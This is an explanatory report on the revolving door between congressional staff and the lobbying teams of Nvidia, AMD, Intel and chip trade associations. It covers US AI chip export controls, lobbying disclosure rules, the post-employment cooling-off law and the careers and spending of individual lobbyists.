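# Former congressional staff in the lobbying operations of Nvidia, AMD, Intel and other chip makers

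## Chip export rules, the committees that oversee them, and the law on former staff

Nvidia, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Intel are the best-known American makers of computer processors, and all three pay people to lobby the US government. Some of these lobbyists used to work for Congress as members' aides or committee staff. Movement between government posts and lobbying jobs is usually called the revolving door. The practice is legal within limits, and chip makers took it up later than banks or arms manufacturers did.

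Much of the chip makers' lobbying concerns export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods, here advanced chips for artificial intelligence, to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these rules for chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed and can change. Companies lobby both BIS and Congress through in-house lobbyists, outside firms, and their main trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA).

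### The chip rules since 2022

BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded thresholds for both computing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its leading products for training AI, exceeded both. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with data connections slower than the limit. In October 2023 BIS closed that route by dropping the connection-speed test and adding a measure of performance per unit of chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20.

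A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on AI chip sales worldwide. The rule let close allies buy almost freely, capped the quantity most other countries could buy, and kept China and other countries under US arms embargoes shut out. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

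By then the new administration had tightened the controls on China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences after all. The government gave both the demand and the assurance directly to the company, bypassing the ordinary process of publishing a regulation. A company with good access to a few officials has more to gain under such a system than under one with published rules and comment periods.

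In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25 per cent share. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal for chips of that class with case-by-case review. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee's release of licence records dated 19 November, is the fullest account of what followed. It shows that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) dates the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026)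 reports that all four Chinese companies the committee singled out are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies.

Far fewer chips seem to have been shipped than approved. EconoTimes reported that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His estimate covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Part of the obstacle was Beijing's own case-by-case import licensing. Beijing waited until August to let a limited number of H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under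 case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Most of each company's US-licensed allowance, which James put at up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

By late November 2026, H200 sales to China were lawful with a licence, and BIS had granted licences in bulk. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* attributed some of the speed to Kessler, who had pressed staff to expedite approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. Congress did not vote on any of these steps, from the first rule to the latest licence, so anyone who says a former congressional aide influenced one of them has to explain how the aide's work reached the executive branch.

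### The committees and their staff

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs have jurisdiction over export controls. A bill to tighten or loosen the chip rules normally goes to one of them first. Senate Banking also examines the president's nominee to run BIS. Both committees question officials and demand records. The November release was an unusual use of that power, because the Export Control Reform Act normally keeps licence applications confidential. House Foreign Affairs Chairman Brian Mast relied on authority under the same Act to publish them, and his committee called the result the most detailed public disclosure in the Act's history.

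The House created its Select Committee on China (formally the Select Committee on the Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party) in January 2023. The committee can investigate, hold hearings and recommend legislation, but it cannot advance a bill. Its influence comes from publicity and from members who also sit on committees with that power.

House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation have broad remits over technology and industry, but neither committee leads on export controls. Chip makers have other business with them, such as AI regulation, though the subjects overlap in practice. When Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, testified to the Senate committee on AI competition in May 2025, chip exports came up. Chip provisions can also bypass the ordinary committee route. Members often try to attach them to the National Defense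 Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, because it is one of the few bills almost certain to pass. The Export Control Reform Act itself became law inside an NDAA.

Most congressional aides work for either a member or a committee, and a smaller group works for party leaders. A member's personal staff cover every subject the member votes on. They usually rise from legislative correspondent, who answers letters, to legislative assistant, legislative director and then chief of staff. Committee staff work for the committee's majority or minority, specialise in its field, and draft and negotiate its bills. A former chief of staff probably offers a chip company knowledge of one member and many contacts, while a former Foreign Affairs counsel is more likely to know the export statute, the officials who apply it and the compromises behind its wording.

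A person whose filing lists only a senator's office may also have done a good deal of committee work. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Employment Negotiations and Recusal Quick Reference* (2020) recognises personal office staff with "substantive committee responsibilities", who help to draft a committee's bills or assist at its hearings and drafting sessions. Staff who only follow a committee's work for the senator do not fall into this category.

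### How to read a lobbying filing

Most of what outsiders know about these hires comes from filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA). *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, sets out who has to register. A person is a lobbyist for a client only if they make more than one lobbying contact, meaning a communication to a covered official on the client's behalf, and spend at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period. Under the statute, as published by GovInfo, those activities include both contacts and the preparation, planning and background research intended for use in them.

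Registration also depends on how much is spent on lobbying in a quarter. An outside firm does not have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less, and a company with in-house lobbyists does not have to register if it spends $16,000 or less. Above those amounts, the firm or company must register within 45 days.

It then reports every quarter, within 20 days of the quarter's end. The report gives:

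- general issue codes and the specific issues, with bill numbers where there are any;
- the chambers of Congress and the federal agencies that its lobbyists contacted;
- the lobbyists active on each issue;
- income or spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000 once it reaches $5,000.

Filers do not have to state on the form which member, committee or aide a lobbyist spoke to, or which side of a bill the client took. "House of Representatives" may mean the chairman of Foreign Affairs or a first-term member with no role in export policy. A company's total includes what it pays outside firms and the share of its trade association dues that goes to lobbying, so adding Nvidia's figure to those of its outside firms counts the same dollars twice. The names of the outside firms' lobbyists appear only in those firms' own filings.

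The "covered official position" entry in lobbying filings is useful for tracing careers. When a firm or company first lists a lobbyist for a client, it must give any covered post the person held in the previous twenty years, including paid jobs with a member of Congress, a committee or a party leader. The Vogel Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2025), which the Washington firm filed when it took on Nvidia that August, is a fair example. It names six lobbyists. One had been chief counsel to Senate Majority Leader Bill Frist, another had risen from legislative correspondent to chief of staff in the office of Representative Timothy V. Johnson, and a third had held posts in the White House and executive agencies. The entries for the other three are blank. The firm listed the subject only as "international trade in the semiconductor industry" and artificial intelligence, so a search of filings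 for the words "export controls" would miss the registration.

A blank entry is weak evidence that someone never worked in government. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House require a lobbyist's past government post to be disclosed only once per client, so later reports can omit it, and a job that ended more than twenty years earlier never has to appear. Some filers also make mistakes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits lobbying filings for Congress, examined 101 quarterly reports covering July 2024 to June 2025. It estimated in *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) that about 22 per cent of all such reports may not have properly disclosed past posts, with a margin of error of up to nine percentage points. It is therefore worth comparing the filing with a company announcement or career profile.

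The larger gap is people who never appear in the filings. The official guidance gives the example of a law firm where one lawyer contacts officials but spends only 15 per cent of her time for the client on lobbying, below the 20 per cent threshold, while a colleague spends 25 per cent and contacts nobody. Neither is a lobbyist, and the firm need not register however much the client pays. Similarly, a former committee aide could spend every working day telling a chip maker whom to see and what to ask for, and stay out of the filings by leaving the conversations to others. If the company has registered for other reasons, it includes the cost of that advice in its spending total without naming the adviser. It treats the cost of a chief executive's trip to Washington the same way if the executive falls below the 20 per cent threshold. GAO would not find such people, because its mandate does not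 require it to look for organisations that failed to register.

Reporting deadlines leave a smaller gap in disclosure. A company that added a lobbyist to an existing registration in October 2026 does not have to disclose the lobbyist's name until its fourth-quarter report, due on 20 January 2027.

### The cooling-off period

Federal criminal law, at 18 U.S.C. 207(e), restricts what senior congressional aides may do in their first year after leaving. It covers House aides whose pay in a member's, committee's or leadership office reached 75 per cent of a member's salary for at least 60 days in their last twelve months. Members still earn $174,000, so the threshold for 2026 is $130,500, or $10,875 a month, according to the House Ethics Committee's *The 2026 Outside Earned Income Limit and Salaries Triggering the Financial Disclosure* (2026). The Senate uses the same figure and also has a rule,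 Rule 37, for aides who earn less. The year starts when aides leave the payroll, which may be weeks after they stop working.

| Last post in Congress | Whom the aide may not lobby for one year |
|---|---|
| House member's office, $130,500 or more | That member and the member's staff |
| House committee, $130,500 or more | The committee's current members and staff, and any member who sat on it in the aide's last twelve months there |
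| House leadership, $130,500 or more | Current House leaders and their staff |
| Any of these House offices, below $130,500 | Nobody |
| Any Senate office, $130,500 or more | Every senator and all Senate staff |
| Senator's office, below $130,500 | That office, plus any committee for which the aide did substantive work |
| Senate committee, below $130,500 | That committee's members and staff |

Within those limits, the ban covers any communication meant to influence official action on someone else's behalf, according to the House Ethics Committee's *Negotiations for Future Employment and Restrictions on Post-Employment for House Staff* (2024). This includes a call to arrange a meeting that the former aide will not attend. Silent attendance at a meeting can also count. For committee staff, the ban extends to every subject of official business, including those the committee does not handle.

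The contacts that the law still allows matter more to a chip company than the ones it bans. If Nvidia hires a well-paid aide from House Foreign Affairs, the aide cannot approach that committee about anything for a year. But the aide may immediately lobby Senate Banking, the rest of the House and, above all, BIS, because the section does not restrict a former congressional aide's contacts with the executive branch on behalf of a private company. The aide may also advise colleagues on how to lobby Foreign Affairs, as long as they don't use the aide's name. An aide from Senate Banking on the same pay faces a wider ban, covering the whole Senate, but can lobby the House and BIS immediately. A House aide on $130,000 can lobby a former boss the day after leaving.

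Each violation of the law carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it is wilful, as well as fines. The Justice Department brings the cases. The House Ethics Committee cites only a handful, including that of a former Senate aide who was sentenced to a year's probation in 2012.

Aides above the pay threshold must also report job negotiations to their chamber's ethics committee within three business days and recuse themselves from matters that pose a conflict of interest. In the House, a first exploratory conversation does not count as a negotiation, while in the Senate the duty begins only once an employer has made an offer. These staff reports are not public, so outsiders generally cannot tell whether an aide was discussing a job with a chip maker while working on a chip bill. Departure dates are easier to find, at least for the Senate. The U.S. Senate's public *Post Employment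 Lobbying Restrictions (2023)* lists each restricted person's name, former office, and the restriction's start and end dates.

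## Up to 2024: hiring by Intel, AMD and the chip trade association

Chip companies recruited from government well before the export rules of October 2022. In the summer of 2020, The Hill's *Mini-exodus of Trump officials from Commerce to lobby on semiconductors* reported that three senior Commerce Department officials had left within about a month for the Washington offices of chip companies. Rich Ashooh, an assistant secretary at the Bureau of Industry and Security, went to Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. Patrick Wilson, who had directed the department's business liaison office, joined the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. John Cooney left the International Trade Administration for SkyWater Technology, a US manufacturer with defence customers. In May 2020, Commerce had restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei of chips made abroad with US technology. John Neuffer,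 president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, told The Hill that the industry had "bulked up its presence" as Washington paid it more attention.

All three came from the executive branch. The former congressional aide in the story was Peter Cleveland, who ran the Washington office of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. Cleveland had been chief of staff to Senator Dianne Feinstein and then lobbied for Intel until TSMC hired him in 2019. Several of the people below also held other jobs between leaving Congress and joining their current employer.

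### From Michael McCaul's office to the SIA

Zach Isakowitz, by contrast, went straight from the House to the industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Zach Isakowitz Joins SIA as Director of Government Affairs* (12 October 2023) described him as the former legislative director to Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican. McCaul had chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which leads on export controls, since January.

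The SIA's announcement instead stressed the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which gave companies subsidies and a tax credit for building chip factories in the United States. McCaul was a lead sponsor of the act, and Isakowitz was a lead staffer for him before it passed and during its early implementation, according to the biography *Zach Isakowitz* from ITIF, a Washington think tank. He advised McCaul on semiconductors, artificial intelligence, research, appropriations and the affairs of his district between Austin and Houston. He was also the lead aide for the Congressional Semiconductor Caucus, an informal group of members interested in the industry. Before that he had worked at the Treasury, including as public affairs director for the office that oversees financial sanctions.

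Neither document mentions export controls. Isakowitz worked in McCaul's personal office, not for the committee, though he presumably knew some of the committee's staff. The public record suggests that the SIA wanted someone who had helped to pass the subsidy law and could help to protect it, a narrower purpose than McCaul's chairmanship might imply.

Whether the cooling-off rule applied to Isakowitz depends on his pay. In 2023, as now, the threshold was $10,875 a month for at least 60 days. LegiStorm's *Rep. Michael McCaul (R-Texas, 10th)*, a page of House payroll records, lists him as coalitions director and shows that he received $24,999.99 for April to June 2023, or about $100,000 a year. His rate was the same in the first quarter, for which LegiStorm also lists a separate $2,500 payment that most of his colleagues received too. Even with that payment, his January income comes to about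 $10,833, just below the threshold.

The lobbying ban would have applied to him only if his pay had risen by about 30 per cent for two months, either in late 2022 or in the summer of 2023. That is possible but unlikely, and the payroll records for those months would show whether it happened. If it did, he was barred from lobbying McCaul and McCaul's staff until about October 2024; otherwise he could legally lobby them from his first day at the SIA. Either way, he could lobby the other members of the Foreign Affairs Committee, because he had not worked for the committee.

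The SIA lobbied on that committee's bills during his first year. In its report for July to September 2024, when it spent $400,000, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) listed seven numbered bills under consideration by House Foreign Affairs, as well as BIS's controls on advanced computing chips. It named Isakowitz as a lobbyist on both, but it named the same three people, Isakowitz, David Isaacs and Molly O'Leary, for all nine subjects in the report, including immigration and environmental rules. The filing therefore doesn't establish that Isakowitz personally worked on export bills or discussed them with McCaul. The association's 2025 staff list, *SIA Team*, gave his focus as CHIPS Act implementation, research funding and the workforce.

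The column for past government posts is blank beside Isakowitz's name in both the 2024 report and the SIA's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the third quarter of 2025. His House post should appear in the first report that named him, probably the one for the last quarter of 2023. By the third quarter of 2025, the association was also lobbying on new bills aimed at AI chips. Isakowitz later moved to Nvidia.

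### The SIA's other recruits

By the second quarter of 2026, the SIA's filings listed James Redstone, another former House aide, in place of Isakowitz. Redstone's last post was as a professional staff member on the House Appropriations subcommittee for labour, health and education, according to *James Redstone Joins SIA as Director of Government Affairs* (2026), the trade publication I-Connect007's copy of the February announcement. He had handled the budgets of more than ten agencies, including the federal office for public health emergencies, where he oversaw the creation of a centre to support domestic manufacturing. He had also worked on workforce and education policy at the White House during the first Trump administration.

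Redstone's committee experience was in a field far from chip exports. Appropriations can affect export policy, and the SIA's 2024 report listed export-licence provisions in documents accompanying the Commerce Department's spending bill, but a different subcommittee writes that bill. His knowledge of how Congress allocates money suits an association with a large interest in federal research grants and factory subsidies. Even if the cooling-off rule barred him from lobbying the Appropriations Committee, he could lobby House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking immediately.

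The SIA's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for that quarter lists Redstone, Isaacs and O'Leary as lobbyists on about a dozen export-related bills. It mentions his Appropriations post but not his White House job. As with Isakowitz, the SIA assigned all its lobbyists to every subject.

The association has hired from the executive branch for expertise on export controls. According to Semiconductor Digest, it hired Meghan Biery from BIS, where she was the senior national security policy adviser and handled export control strategy and its implementation. She had earlier been a director for strategic trade at the National Security Council. Her experience inside the agency that writes the export control rules was something neither Isakowitz nor Redstone had. Semiconductor Digest also reported that the association hired Aaron Woolf from the Treasury office that reviews foreign investments for security risks.

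Policy specialists of this kind may never appear in a lobbying report. I-Connect007's *Jaclyn Kellon, PhD Joins SIA Team* (2025) announced in July that Kellon, a former foreign affairs officer, would handle supply chain security and cybersecurity for the SIA. The association's filing for that quarter does not name her. The rules allow this if her colleagues made the lobbying contacts.

### In-house lobbyists at Intel and AMD

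Intel and AMD have both employed lobbyists with experience in Congress. The table covers those the two companies named in filings between early 2025 and early 2026. It leaves out Bruce Andrews and David Shahoulian, who worked at Intel before joining Nvidia. The filings list all seven people in the table as lobbyists on export controls, so the last column gives their other subjects.

| Company and lobbyist | Work in Congress | Dates known | Other subjects |
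|---|---|---|---|
| Intel: Erin Adrian | Senior adviser to Senator Maria Cantwell | With Intel since 2017 | Tax, manufacturing, research, education, labour |
| Intel: Stephen Pinkos | Staff director, House Judiciary Committee; policy director and general counsel to House Majority Whip Kevin McCarthy | McCarthy was whip from 2011 to 2014 | Manufacturing, research, education |
| Intel: Eminence Griffin | Procurement counsel, House Small Business Committee | None | Appropriations, defence, procurement, telecoms |
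| AMD: Tim Keating | Several House posts, not specified | Joined AMD in December 2024 | CHIPS Act, outbound investment, tax |
| AMD: Grant Gardner | Staff of House Speaker John Boehner | 2012 to 2014 | CHIPS Act, AI policy, tax |
| AMD: Molly Abboud | Staff assistant and deputy scheduler to Senator Deb Fischer | In AMD's filings by early 2026 | AI policy, outbound investment |
| AMD: Daniel Ricchetti | Staff assistant, operations director, legislative aide and policy analyst, Senate Foreign Relations Committee | In AMD's filings by early 2026 | AI policy, outbound investment |

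The Intel names come from a *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the third quarter of 2025, which lists Griffin, Adrian and Pinkos alongside Allen Thompson and Jordan Haas. The filing is identifiable as Intel's because its registrant numbers match those that Thompson (2026) gave for the company in a personal disclosure in June 2026. The column for past posts is blank for all five, and most of the backgrounds come from Legis1, a congressional news and data service. Thompson and Haas have no listed job in Congress. According to Legis1, Thompson had worked for a defence contractor and Haas for a trade group of internet companies.

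Pinkos had already lobbied for AMD, an Intel competitor. ProPublica's *Lobbying Relationship* lists him as one of three outside lobbyists for AMD. It also lists his disclosed past jobs, including the McCarthy post and one at the Commerce Department on intellectual property.

Intel's filing is more informative than the SIA's because it lists different lobbyists for different subjects. Griffin, the former procurement counsel, was the only lobbyist on government procurement, and Adrian was the only one on labour rules for construction under the CHIPS Act. All five worked on trade, where the filing lists two proposals. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to include a way to check their location, and the GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority over buyers in China. But Intel cited the CHIPS Act under ten of the report's thirteen subject headings, and export controls or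 chip export bills under only three. Its choice of lobbyists fits its interests, since Intel had the most to gain from factory subsidies and a much smaller share of the AI chip market than Nvidia.

KVIA (2025), a Texas television station, counted 28 people who had represented Intel in the first part of 2025. Most worked for outside firms rather than for Intel itself, and most of the 28 had worked in government, a count that includes agencies as well as Congress.

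AMD assembled much of its present team later. On 9 December 2024 AMD (2024) announced that Tim Keating would lead government relations and regulatory affairs. He had done similar work at Boeing for more than 14 years and at Honeywell before that. Before Honeywell he was staff director for legislative affairs at the White House. His jobs in the House were long past, and AMD was probably more interested in his years at companies that need government approval for many of their foreign sales.

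AMD (2025) marked Keating as a new lobbyist in its first report of 2025 but left his past government jobs blank, probably because those jobs had ended more than twenty years earlier. By the last quarter of 2025, AMD no longer listed him. He may have left, or he may just have spent too little time lobbying to qualify as a lobbyist.

Gardner reached AMD through the Commerce Department, according to *Grant Gardner, AMD*, a biography published by SEMI, a trade association for the chip supply chain. After working in Boehner's office, he worked for the Republican National Committee during two elections. In 2017 he joined Commerce as a senior adviser to Secretary Wilbur Ross in the business liaison office, the office that Patrick Wilson left for MediaTek. Gardner's AMD duties include export controls. The biography lists trade missions and "tech competition" among his work at Commerce but doesn't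 mention licensing, so he may have been more valuable to AMD for knowing the department's leadership than for knowing BIS's procedures.

In August 2025 AMD advertised for a more junior lobbyist. *Government Relations Manager* (2025), in the version posted with the Public Affairs Council, a professional association, asked for "strong Hill experience" and an interest in technology policy. The successful candidate would follow bills and hearings, draft legislative proposals and put the company's case to congressional staff. AMD preferred candidates who were familiar with congressional committees, and named six as examples, including House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. This is unusually direct evidence of what a chip company wanted from a former aide, but someone could gain that familiarity in a member's office or at a trade association, without having worked for a committee.

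Abboud and Ricchetti first appear in AMD's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026. Either may have filled the advertised post, though the filing does not give job titles. Ricchetti had also worked at the State Department, on relations with cities and states and as a senior adviser. His committee, Senate Foreign Relations, does not oversee chip exports, although its House counterpart does.

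The timing suggests that AMD hired the two former Senate aides in response to new bills in Congress about its products. Early in 2025, AMD reported that its export lobbying concerned rule changes and "no specific legislation". By the last quarter, AMD (2026) reported lobbying on the Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act, and its quarterly spending had risen from $590,000 to $1.67 million. The next report added the two former Senate aides and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block some AI chip sales.

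AMD also bought similar experience from outside firms. It hired Cornerstone Government Affairs in August 2025. According to Legis1, Cornerstone charged AMD $80,000 a quarter, and its team included Stacy Rich, a former leadership staff director for Senator Patty Murray. A filing published by the U.S. Senate also lists Christopher Hodgson, who had managed floor business for Steve Scalise when Scalise was House majority whip. Leadership aides like these know when a bill will get a vote and which members might change their votes, which is useful in lobbying on any subject.

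AMD's China sales depended on executive decisions, and its lobbying drew on White House connections as well as former congressional aides. Its largest outside contract on Legis1's list, at $280,000, was with Ballard Partners. Revolving Door Project's *Lisa Su*, a profile by a group critical of corporate influence, notes that one of Ballard's lobbyists for AMD was a White House aide in Trump's first term and that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, used to work for the firm. Su, AMD's chief executive, chairs the SIA's board, and in March 2026 the administration chose her for the president's council of science advisers. By the group's count, AMD had spent $8.72 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2025 and the SIA $3.8 million.

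### Few hires from the export-control committees

Nine people in this account moved from Congress, directly or after other jobs, into the in-house lobbying teams of the SIA, Intel and AMD. Their filings, biographies and announcements list no job on the staff of the House Foreign Affairs or Senate Banking committees. Isakowitz came closest, through his work for McCaul. Keating's case is less certain, because AMD did not say which House offices had employed him.

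The clearest example of a hire from one of those committees is Mary Bischoping, whom SEMI appointed senior director of public policy and advocacy in 2026. SEMI represents more than 3,000 companies, many of which make equipment and materials. Bischoping had been senior counsel to House Foreign Affairs and staff director of its subcommittee on South and Central Asia, and then worked at the State Department on subjects that included AI and cybersecurity. The subcommittee post was not an export-control job, but a counsel to the full committee is well placed to know its legislation. In its report for the second quarter, SEMI (2026) listed her under trade, where it also named the Export Control Reform Act, export licences and the Chip Security Act.

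SEMI also employed Marc Coldiron, a former supervisory specialist at BIS, so it and she together gave the association lobbyists from both the committee and the agency. Three of its other lobbyists had worked elsewhere in Congress, for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the House Science Committee and individual members. One was Royal Kastens, who succeeded John Cooney as SEMI's head of advocacy. SEMI described Kastens's Senate committee work as European affairs and security assistance. Cooney was one of the three Commerce officials who had moved to the industry in 2020.

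### Nvidia before 2025

Nvidia had built nothing comparable by the end of 2024. Although the 2022 controls covered its leading products, it had few if any registered lobbyists on staff and relied on outside firms. One was the Nickles Group, founded by the former Republican senator Don Nickles, which registered to lobby for Nvidia effective 1 June 2023, four months before BIS tightened the controls again. Nvidia's lobbying budget was also small. Legis1 reported that the company tripled its spending to $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, which implies that it had been spending little more than $600,000 a quarter. Intel, by then much smaller than Nvidia, spent $970,000 on in-house lobbying that quarter.

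## 2025 to mid-2026: Nvidia builds its own lobbying team

Nvidia's registration as an employer of lobbyists took effect on 31 March 2025, and it reported spending $940,000 on lobbying in the quarter that ended that day. The report's list of issues, as reproduced by the financial data service Quiver Quantitative, includes BIS's interim final rule 00636 (the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion) but no pending bill. Nvidia's own staff seem to have started by lobbying on a regulation and taken up legislation later in the year.

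Within a year the company had five registered lobbyists. In its report for January to March 2026, Nvidia (2026) listed dated government posts for four of them, including Zach Isakowitz, whose posts the Semiconductor Industry Association had left blank. The table shows the team at the end of March 2026.

| Lobbyist | Work in Congress | Other government posts | Private employers before Nvidia | At Nvidia by |
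|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ned Finkle | None listed | None listed | Not stated | January 2025 |
| Stewart Barber | Policy adviser to Senator Saxby Chambliss, March 2010 to January 2013 | Office of the US Trade Representative, July 2017 to February 2019; White House, March 2019 to January 2021 | Corley Consulting, SIA, Synopsys | Third quarter of 2025 |
| Zachary Isakowitz | Legislative director and coalitions director to Representative Michael McCaul, March 2021 to October 2023 | Treasury, March 2017 to January 2021 | SIA | Third quarter of 2025 |
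| Flynn Rico-Johnson | Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, July 2015 to October 2018; legislative director, then deputy chief of staff, to Representative Doris Matsui, October 2019 to June 2024 | First Responder Network Authority, November 2018 to October 2019; Federal Communications Commission (FCC), June 2024 to June 2025 | None | Third quarter of 2025 |
| David Shahoulian | House Judiciary Committee and Representative Zoe Lofgren, March 2007 to June 2014 and January 2017 to January 2021 | Department of Homeland Security, June 2014 to January 2017 and January to September 2021 | Intel | Third quarter of 2025 |

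Each person had joined Nvidia by the date in the last column. Finkle was already vice president for government affairs when he published the company's attack on the diffusion rule in January 2025. Legis1 named all five in its account of the third quarter and said it was Rico-Johnson's first quarter on an Nvidia filing. Both the SIA and Nvidia listed Isakowitz in their reports for that quarter, so he probably changed jobs during it. Barber and Shahoulian may have joined somewhat earlier.

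### How they reached the company

Four of the five people on the list had worked in Congress, for about 25 years in total, but none came to Nvidia straight from there. Isakowitz came from the SIA, Shahoulian from Intel and Rico-Johnson from the FCC. Barber had worked for the SIA and for Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, according to SEMI's *Stewart Barber, NVIDIA*. She had also run a coalition that campaigned for federal research funding while at the consulting firm Corley. If time at Intel and the SIA counts as training, at least three of the four had learned the industry's business in Washington before Nvidia hired them.

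The delay also meant that the congressional cooling-off rule restricted none of them at Nvidia. Isakowitz had left the House almost two years earlier, and any ban on Rico-Johnson would have expired in June 2025, a year after the job with Matsui ended.

None of the four had worked for House Foreign Affairs or Senate Banking, the committees with power over export controls. Only Shahoulian had held a committee post. The Council on Foreign Relations' *David Shahoulian*, a biography from his time at Intel, describes him as chief counsel to the House Judiciary Committee's immigration subcommittee, where he advised members on work visas, border enforcement, asylum and refugees. At Homeland Security he was deputy general counsel and then assistant secretary for border and immigration policy.

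Intel hired him in November 2021 to direct workforce policy, which meant lobbying on education, labour law, employee benefits, immigration and patents. According to Legis1, he also lobbied for Intel on CHIPS Act implementation. Nvidia's report lists him under export controls and has no entry for immigration, so the company presumably hired him because he was a senior lawyer who knew the House and the chip industry. He also had a long connection with Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of San Jose, near Nvidia's headquarters.

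Two of the others, Rico-Johnson and Isakowitz, have ties to the subsidy law. McCaul and Matsui together introduced the House version of what became the CHIPS Act in June 2020, when Rico-Johnson was Matsui's legislative director. Isakowitz joined McCaul's office in March 2021 and worked on the bill before it passed. Working on a bill of that size lets a congressional aide get to know the members and staff who care about semiconductors, many of whom later took an interest in chip exports.

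Their executive-branch experience may have mattered more. Barber and Isakowitz worked for Republicans, and both worked in the first Trump administration for nearly its entire term. One of Isakowitz's jobs at the Treasury was special assistant to the under secretary responsible for sanctions. Rico-Johnson and Shahoulian worked for Democrats, so the team could approach both parties in Congress. Half of its former aides also had old colleagues in the administration that was deciding what Nvidia could sell.

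Nvidia's own report fits that reading. On trade, the company disclosed lobbying the House, the Senate, the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the White House science office. It listed all five lobbyists under every subject, from trade to energy, so the report doesn't show which lobbyist contacted which office. SEMI's biography of Barber says Barber "leads on U.S. Congressional and Executive Branch engagement".

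### A mistaken account of one hire

Legis1 misdescribed Rico-Johnson's career in its summary of a filing. It reported that Nvidia had "recently hired Flynn Rico-Johnson from Senator Amy Klobuchar's office". Because Klobuchar is a prominent advocate of stricter antitrust law for technology companies, Legis1 inferred that Nvidia was preparing for more scrutiny of its market power.

According to Nvidia's filing, Rico-Johnson left Klobuchar in October 2018, almost seven years before joining the company. Rico-Johnson then spent a year at the First Responder Network Authority (a Commerce Department body that oversees a communications network for emergency services), nearly five years with Matsui and a year advising FCC Commissioner Geoffrey Starks. Legis1 also credited Rico-Johnson with eight years in the House and Senate, which is correct only if the Matsui years are included. The mistake probably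 came from the filing's layout, which lists the whole career in one crowded box, with Klobuchar at the end.

Rico-Johnson had not worked for Klobuchar recently, so the antitrust inference has little support. Nvidia disclosed lobbying on competition policy, but it assigned the subject to all five lobbyists and had already listed it in its report for the first quarter of 2025, before Rico-Johnson left the FCC. Rico-Johnson's career focused more consistently on telecommunications, which has little to do with chip exports.

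Legis1 also wrote that Barber had represented Intel on export controls and the CHIPS Act, but SEMI's biography of her does not mention Intel. Both accounts can be right if Intel was a client while she worked at Corley, but the evidence is too weak to count her among Intel's former employees.

### Spending by quarter

Nvidia paid two outside firms $80,000 each in the first quarter of 2024, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing Bloomberg, put Nvidia's 2025 lobbying spending at $4.9 million, seven times the 2024 total. That implies Nvidia spent about $700,000 in 2024, with an average of about $180,000 in each of the last three quarters.

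| Quarter | Reported spending |
|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | $160,000, all to outside firms |
| January to March 2025 | $940,000 |
| April to June 2025 | $620,000 |
| July to September 2025 | $1.9 million, later amended |
| October to December 2025 | $1.44 million, later amended to $1.46 million |
| January to March 2026 | $1.29 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.25 million |

Nvidia's lobbying spending peaked in the third quarter of 2025, when the company was adding staff and hiring outside firms and Congress was considering chip provisions for the annual defence bill. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) put AMD's spending in that quarter at $1.5 million and Meta's, the highest of any technology company, at $5.8 million. Nvidia had caught up with other chip makers but still spent far less than the largest internet companies. By the second quarter of 2026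 it had also fallen behind Anthropic, which spent $1.97 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

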